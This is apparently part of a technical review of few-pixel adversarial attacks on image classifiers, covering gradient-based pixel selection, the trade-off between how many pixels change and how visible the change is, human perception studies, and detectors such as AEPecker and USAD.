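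The experiment doesn't establish that receptive fields are the main cause, because neighbouring pixels that share a receptive field usually also belong to the same part of the same object. A convolutional filter responds to an added spot in the same way wherever it appears, so the low success rate at random positions must come from the surrounding picture or from later layers. And if receptive fields were the main cause, one might expect networks with different filters to have different success rates.

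### How well the gradient predicts a full pixel change

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, in which many small effects add up. This explanation extends to a few large changes only if the slope of the network's output at the original picture still predicts what happens when a pixel goes all the way to black, white or another extreme colour.

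*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this with the measurements behind GRS's rules. On pictures for which a search had not fooled the classifier just before its 1,000th step, the researchers tried changing every unchanged pixel to the extreme colour favoured by the gradient. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and true changes in the margin would mean that the predictions were right up to a constant scale and offset.

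| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT and sTRADES | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| ImageNet, four trained against ℓ∞ attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.21 |

Even on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient accounts for only about 1% to 8% of the variation in the true effects. On one of them, for the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted effect, the predicted drop in the margin averaged 0.46 per pixel, but the true drop averaged 0.07. For a picture with a margin of 2, the prediction would imply that changing five such pixels is enough, while the true average would imply 28. Changing most other pixels raised the margin slightly on average, so a randomly chosen change tends to make the picture a little harder to misclassify.

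These figures probably understate how useful the gradient is at the start of an attack, because pictures that survive almost 1,000 steps are harder to fool than average and the search has already changed pixels in them. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-based proposals were 2.9 to 10.8 times as likely to succeed as random ones before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as likely before step 1,000.

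Still, treating the network as one linear function around the picture can't explain the pixel counts. That approximation may hold for a shift of 8/255, which this experiment didn't test, and fail for a change about 30 times larger. The calculation that turned a short ℓ2 distance into four pixels fails for the same reason. The results don't rule out the dimpled manifold, because steep slopes close to natural pictures could level off further away, as they seem to on the network where the true effect was a sixth of the predicted one. Nor do they rule out the 2019 argument about m + 1 values, because it recalculates the slopes in every region it crosses.

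The researchers measured the effect of adding one pixel, the effect of restoring another, and the effect of doing both. The sum of the separate effects had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the combined effect. Full pixel changes therefore seem to add up almost as they do in a linear classifier, with each pixel's true effect in place of its gradient. This may help to explain why a few changes are enough. If a few pixels have large effects, an attacker can find them one at a time and combine them.

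However, the test covered only swaps of two pixels, and the correlation could be high simply because restoring a useful pixel has a much larger effect than adding an average one. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch provides some independent support. It measures single-pixel effects directly and then combines them, and on CIFAR-10 it needed far fewer pixels than SparseFool, which relies on the gradient. Why particular pixels have such large true effects remains unexplained.

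## Whether changing fewer pixels makes the change harder to see

Much of the interest in small pixel counts rests on the assumption that people will overlook a change to only a few pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, warn that attacks that alter many pixels risk being noticed. But they concede that a one-pixel attack is hard to hide, because the whole change is concentrated in one pixel. Their one-pixel attack changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by about half the full range, which often leaves a dot that doesn't match its surroundings.

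### The price of fainter changes

The earlier linear classifier with equal weights shows why an attacker who changes fewer pixels must change each one more. Bringing its margin to zero took changes of 0.5 to 200 pixels. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, each lowers the margin by a fifth as much, and the attacker needs 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels. With a limit below about 0.098, even changing every pixel isn't enough. When the weights differ, the count rises faster as the limit shrinks, because each pixel the attacker adds has less influence than the ones already in use.

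Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, measured this trade-off on real networks. Their attack, ATOS, minimises the sum of three terms: a loss that falls as the network moves towards a wrong label, a smooth version of the pixel count, and a smooth version of the largest change to any value. In the smooth count, each pixel contributes

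*1 − e^(−s/2σ²),*

where s is the sum of the squared changes to its three colour values. As in σ-zero, the sum approaches the true count as σ shrinks. The attack starts with a larger σ, which makes the function easier to minimise, and shrinks it in stages.

Only the third term keeps the changes faint. The table compares the two versions when any wrong label counts as a success. Both fooled the network on every picture.

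| Network | Pixels changed, any strength | Pixels changed, faint | Largest change in the faint version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6 | 48 | 8 levels of 255 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 98 | 739 | 5 levels |
| ImageNet, ViT-S/16 (a transformer) | 211 | 459 | 5 levels |

Keeping the changes faint took about eight times as many pixels on the two convolutional networks, but only about twice as many on the transformer. The transformer's ratio is probably too low, because the attack changed 211 pixels on that network when the changes did not have to be faint, and two older attacks in the same comparison changed only 142 and 170.

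ATOS can also keep the changed pixels together by counting small overlapping windows instead of single pixels. With faint changes, this version altered 101 pixels on the CIFAR-10 network and over 1,200 on each ImageNet network. Heshmati and colleagues describe almost all of these changes as imperceptible, but they infer this from the size of the largest change and did not ask viewers.

### Five faint pixels instead of one strong one

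Su and colleagues took a similar approach with differential evolution, the search method behind the one-pixel attack. They let it change five pixels and penalised strong changes. Each candidate in the search received the score

*0.25 · probability of the correct label + 0.75 · size of the colour changes,*

and the search kept the candidates with lower scores. The table gives the results for the setting that produced the faintest changes.

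| Network | Pictures fooled | Average change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv (CIFAR-10) | 71.9% | 20.4 levels of 255 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 72.3% | 14.3 levels |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 56.5% | 23.0 levels |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 31.9% | 2.4 levels |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher success rates, 72.3% for AllConv and 61.3% for VGG16. Those rates come from a different setting, in which the average change was about 25 levels, but the abstract reports them alongside the fainter changes in this table.

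On CIFAR-10, the five changes added up to between 71 and 115 levels per colour channel, less than the 123 to 145 for the single change in the one-pixel attack. Spreading the change over more pixels explains only part of the difference. The one-pixel search had no penalty for strong colours, so it may have used stronger ones than it needed.

The search settings affected the size of the change more than the success rate. Su and colleagues varied F, which controls how far each new candidate lies from the old ones. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate on AllConv only from 70.6% to 72.0%, while the average change grew from 20 to 26 levels.

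Few people could see the change behind the AlexNet result, which was two or three levels in five pixels of a photograph. But the wrong labels had an average probability of only 14.9%, so the network was probably unsure of many pictures before the attack, as in the one-pixel test on AlexNet.

Su and colleagues also compared some of the five-pixel images with one-pixel versions. They judged that the five-pixel changes looked similar or better, with few or none of the altered pixels noticeable. They relied on their own impression of selected examples and did not test viewers.

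### Hiding changes in uneven areas

A limit on the size of each change doesn't guarantee that people will miss it. Croce and Hein point out that almost any variation shows in an area of even colour, such as the sky. In their tests, some changes remained visible with a limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 (about 26 levels) and 0.05 on ImageNet (about 13 levels).

They therefore gave every pixel its own limit, based on how much the picture varies around it. They call the resulting set of limits the σ-map. For a colour picture, it works like this:

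1. For each colour value, compute the standard deviation of that value and the same channel's values in the pixels to its left and right. Do the same with the pixels above and below.
2. Take the smaller of the two standard deviations. Its square root is σ.
3. Restrict the new value to *(1 + λσ) · old value*, where λ must lie between −κ and κ and be the same for all three channels.

The constant κ scales the allowed change, and Croce and Hein used 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Suppose a colour value is 0.5, with 0.2 and 0.8 on either side and 0.4 and 0.6 above and below. The standard deviation is about 0.24 horizontally and 0.08 vertically, and σ is the square root of the smaller one, or about 0.29. The value may then move by up to 0.4 × 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, which is about 15 levels on the 0–255 scale.

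Taking the smaller standard deviation protects straight edges, where a break is easy to spot. A pixel on a vertical edge differs from its neighbours to the left and right but may be identical to those above and below, in which case σ is zero and the pixel cannot change. Using one λ for all three channels mainly makes the pixel lighter or darker instead of giving it a new colour.

In one ImageNet photograph, Croce and Hein changed 0.04% of the pixels (about 20) with no limit on how much each could change, which left clearly visible dots. Changing 2.7% (about 1,350) with the same limit on every pixel was also visible. When they changed 2.7% with limits set by the σ-map, they could not see the difference, even in an enlarged detail. The least visible version had almost 70 times as many changed pixels as the sparsest one. As with the five-pixel attack, the researchers judged the visibility themselves.

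These limits make the network harder to fool. On a CIFAR-10 network with 88.4% accuracy, changing 100 pixels under the σ-map reduced accuracy to 27.6%, whereas changing only ten pixels without restrictions reduced it to 2.2%.

Adversarial training against σ-map changes gave little protection against unrestricted changes, and vice versa. A network trained on σ-map changes kept 62.8% accuracy when 100 pixels were changed under the σ-map, but 5.6% when ten pixels were changed without restriction. A network trained on unrestricted changes kept 34.6% accuracy when 100 pixels were changed under the σ-map. Stronger attacks would probably lower all these figures.

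### What viewers notice

*GreedyFool* (2020) reports the study most directly relevant to one-pixel changes. Sixty people scored how similar CIFAR-10 pictures looked to versions altered by three attacks, with 150 pictures for each attack. All three attacks choose individual pixels without access to gradients. The one-pixel attack received the worst ratings in most classes, because people could easily see the changed pixel. The other two attacks, which take some account of what the eye notices, did better.

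These people had the original for comparison, which makes a changed pixel easier to find. Someone who sees only the altered picture may still notice a dot but take it for dirt or a camera fault. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) describes most one-pixel changes as visible and similar to an image artefact. The similarity scores don't measure how often people notice a change without questioning it.

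*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's perception of small changes with the usual family of size measures, from ℓ0 to ℓ∞, and found that none predicted visibility well. Three more elaborate measures also failed, including one based on a neural network's internal representation of the picture. The paper also surveyed 32 earlier works, 27 of which used measures from this family in attacks. About half of the 27 did so because others had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the measures match perception.

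People seem to agree about which changes look small. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants looked at an original traffic sign or CIFAR-10 picture beside up to 20 related pictures and picked the five closest to it. Their choices were consistent, but ranking the same pictures by the ℓ1 size of the change gave a different order, so disagreement between viewers doesn't explain why the measure fails.

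### When the old label is no longer right

When a classifier changes its answer on an altered picture, the new answer is an error only if the original label still fits. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that a change can be small by any of the usual measures and still greatly alter what people see, for example by removing a few important edges or changing a single pixel. The paper gives no measurements to support this. A single pixel could matter in a very small or schematic picture, such as a low-resolution image of a price where one pixel is the decimal point, but it would rarely matter in a photograph.

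Handwritten digits are more vulnerable. Closing the gap at the top of an open 4 makes it look like a 9, which may take fewer than ten pixels in a picture 28 pixels wide. People could still read most of the digits that Papernot and colleagues altered with JSMA, but JSMA is designed to find pixels that mislead a network. Someone who wanted to mislead people could choose much more effective ones.

In 2018, Sharif and colleagues tested ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits from earlier research with online participants. People often gave different labels to two pictures that were close enough to meet those limits. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes that altered the label people gave but provably could not alter the label certain classifiers gave, so those classifiers mislabeled the changed pictures.

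Certificates for pixel counts could also guarantee errors. Levine and Feizi certified, for half of the MNIST digits, that changing any eight pixels would not change their classifier's label. If eight pixels are enough to turn one of those digits into a different one, the classifier will keep the old label and misread the new digit.

Training can cause a similar problem. Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks to give an image the same label after an attack changed 120 pixels, enough to paint over a distant bird measuring 10 by 12 pixels. If the attack erased the bird, the network should stop labelling the picture a bird. Their attack is designed to mislead the network, not to erase the object, so this may seldom happen in practice. But because it could happen, robustness to ever larger pixel budgets is not necessarily an improvement.

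### Finding and repairing the changed pixels

Strong, isolated changes are also easy for software to find. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, examined 100 CIFAR-10 pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack. On average, about 90% of the changed pixels had at least one extreme colour value. Their detector, AEPecker, looks for such pixels:

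1. Mark colour values that are very low or very high, but skip pixels that are bright in all three channels, which often belong to the sky.
2. Remove large connected areas from the marked set, because attacks on few pixels tend to scatter them.
3. Fill in the remaining marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.
4. Give the original and the repaired picture to a small neural network that has learned to recognise the differences typical of an attack.

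Repairing the picture can also defend against the attack, because the classifier may then label it correctly. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled a classifier before repair.

| Attack | Detected | Correct label after inpainting | Correct label after median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.5% | 96.1% | 85.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 98.4% | 87.3% | 79.8% |

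The detector also raised false alarms on 2.0% of unaltered pictures. That is a low rate for a test set in which half of the pictures are adversarial, but not for ordinary use. If one picture in a thousand were adversarial, only about 5% of the alarms would be genuine.

The inpainting results are somewhat optimistic because Zuo and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds for "very low" and "very high" and reported the best one for each attack. For JSMA, the share of correct labels ranged from 63.2% to 96.1% across these combinations, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might do much worse. Inpainting also made the classifier mislabel 4.4% of the unaltered pictures it had previously labelled correctly.

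A median filter, which is simpler, replaces each value with the median of the values in a small window around it. A lone white pixel among darker ones is never the median, so it disappears. The filter needs no thresholds and still restored most of the labels, but it blurs fine detail throughout the picture.

Methods that simplify the whole picture worked less well. Reducing the number of brightness levels for each colour restored at most 57% of the labels after the ℓ0 attack and 27% after JSMA. A form of compression that keeps only a picture's main patterns restored at most 45% and 27%, respectively. Zuo and colleagues also consider JPEG compression unsuitable against few-pixel attacks, although they give no figures. The likely reason is that JPEG mainly discards fine detail when it is faint, so it would tend to leave strong dots in place.

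Shrinking a photograph to half its width and height by averaging blends each pixel with three others, so a change made to one pixel beforehand keeps only a quarter of its strength. In most experiments on pixel counts, the attacker avoids this loss by changing the picture after it has been resized to the network's input size.

AEPecker depends on extreme colours, so it may miss faint changes like those of the five-pixel attack or the σ-map. Zuo and colleagues tested it only on JSMA and the ℓ0 attack. An attacker who wants to avoid such a detector has a reason to change more pixels by smaller amounts.

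### Attackers who know the defence

Zuo and colleagues also tested AEPecker against an attacker who knew how it worked, and the attacker evaded it on 7 of 100 pictures. Zuo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar approach always got past feature squeezing, a detector that compares the network's outputs before and after simple filtering. The 7% is a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve, because they tried only one approach and named another they had not tested.

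*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that compares a batch of incoming pictures with a set known to be unaltered, rather than looking for extreme colours. The detector uses the classifier's features, which are the values computed just before its final layer. It measures how widely the features spread across the batch and how they vary when it adds faint random noise to each picture. It raises an alarm if the batch differs from the unaltered set by more than chance would explain, with a threshold that allows false alarms on about 5% of unaltered batches.

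On CIFAR-10, the detector USAD caught every batch of 50 pictures altered by sparse PGD, whether the attack had changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels in each. But all 50 pictures in each batch were adversarial, and USAD tests the batch as a whole without identifying which pictures were altered. When Zhou and colleagues mixed ordinary pictures with adversarial ones that had faint changes to every pixel, USAD detected 90% of batches with 20 adversarial pictures but only 35% of those with ten.

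USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten adversarial pictures and almost every batch of 20 when the attacker knew the detector and tried to evade it. This attacker, too, made faint changes to every pixel, so the result may not apply to an informed attacker who changes only a few.
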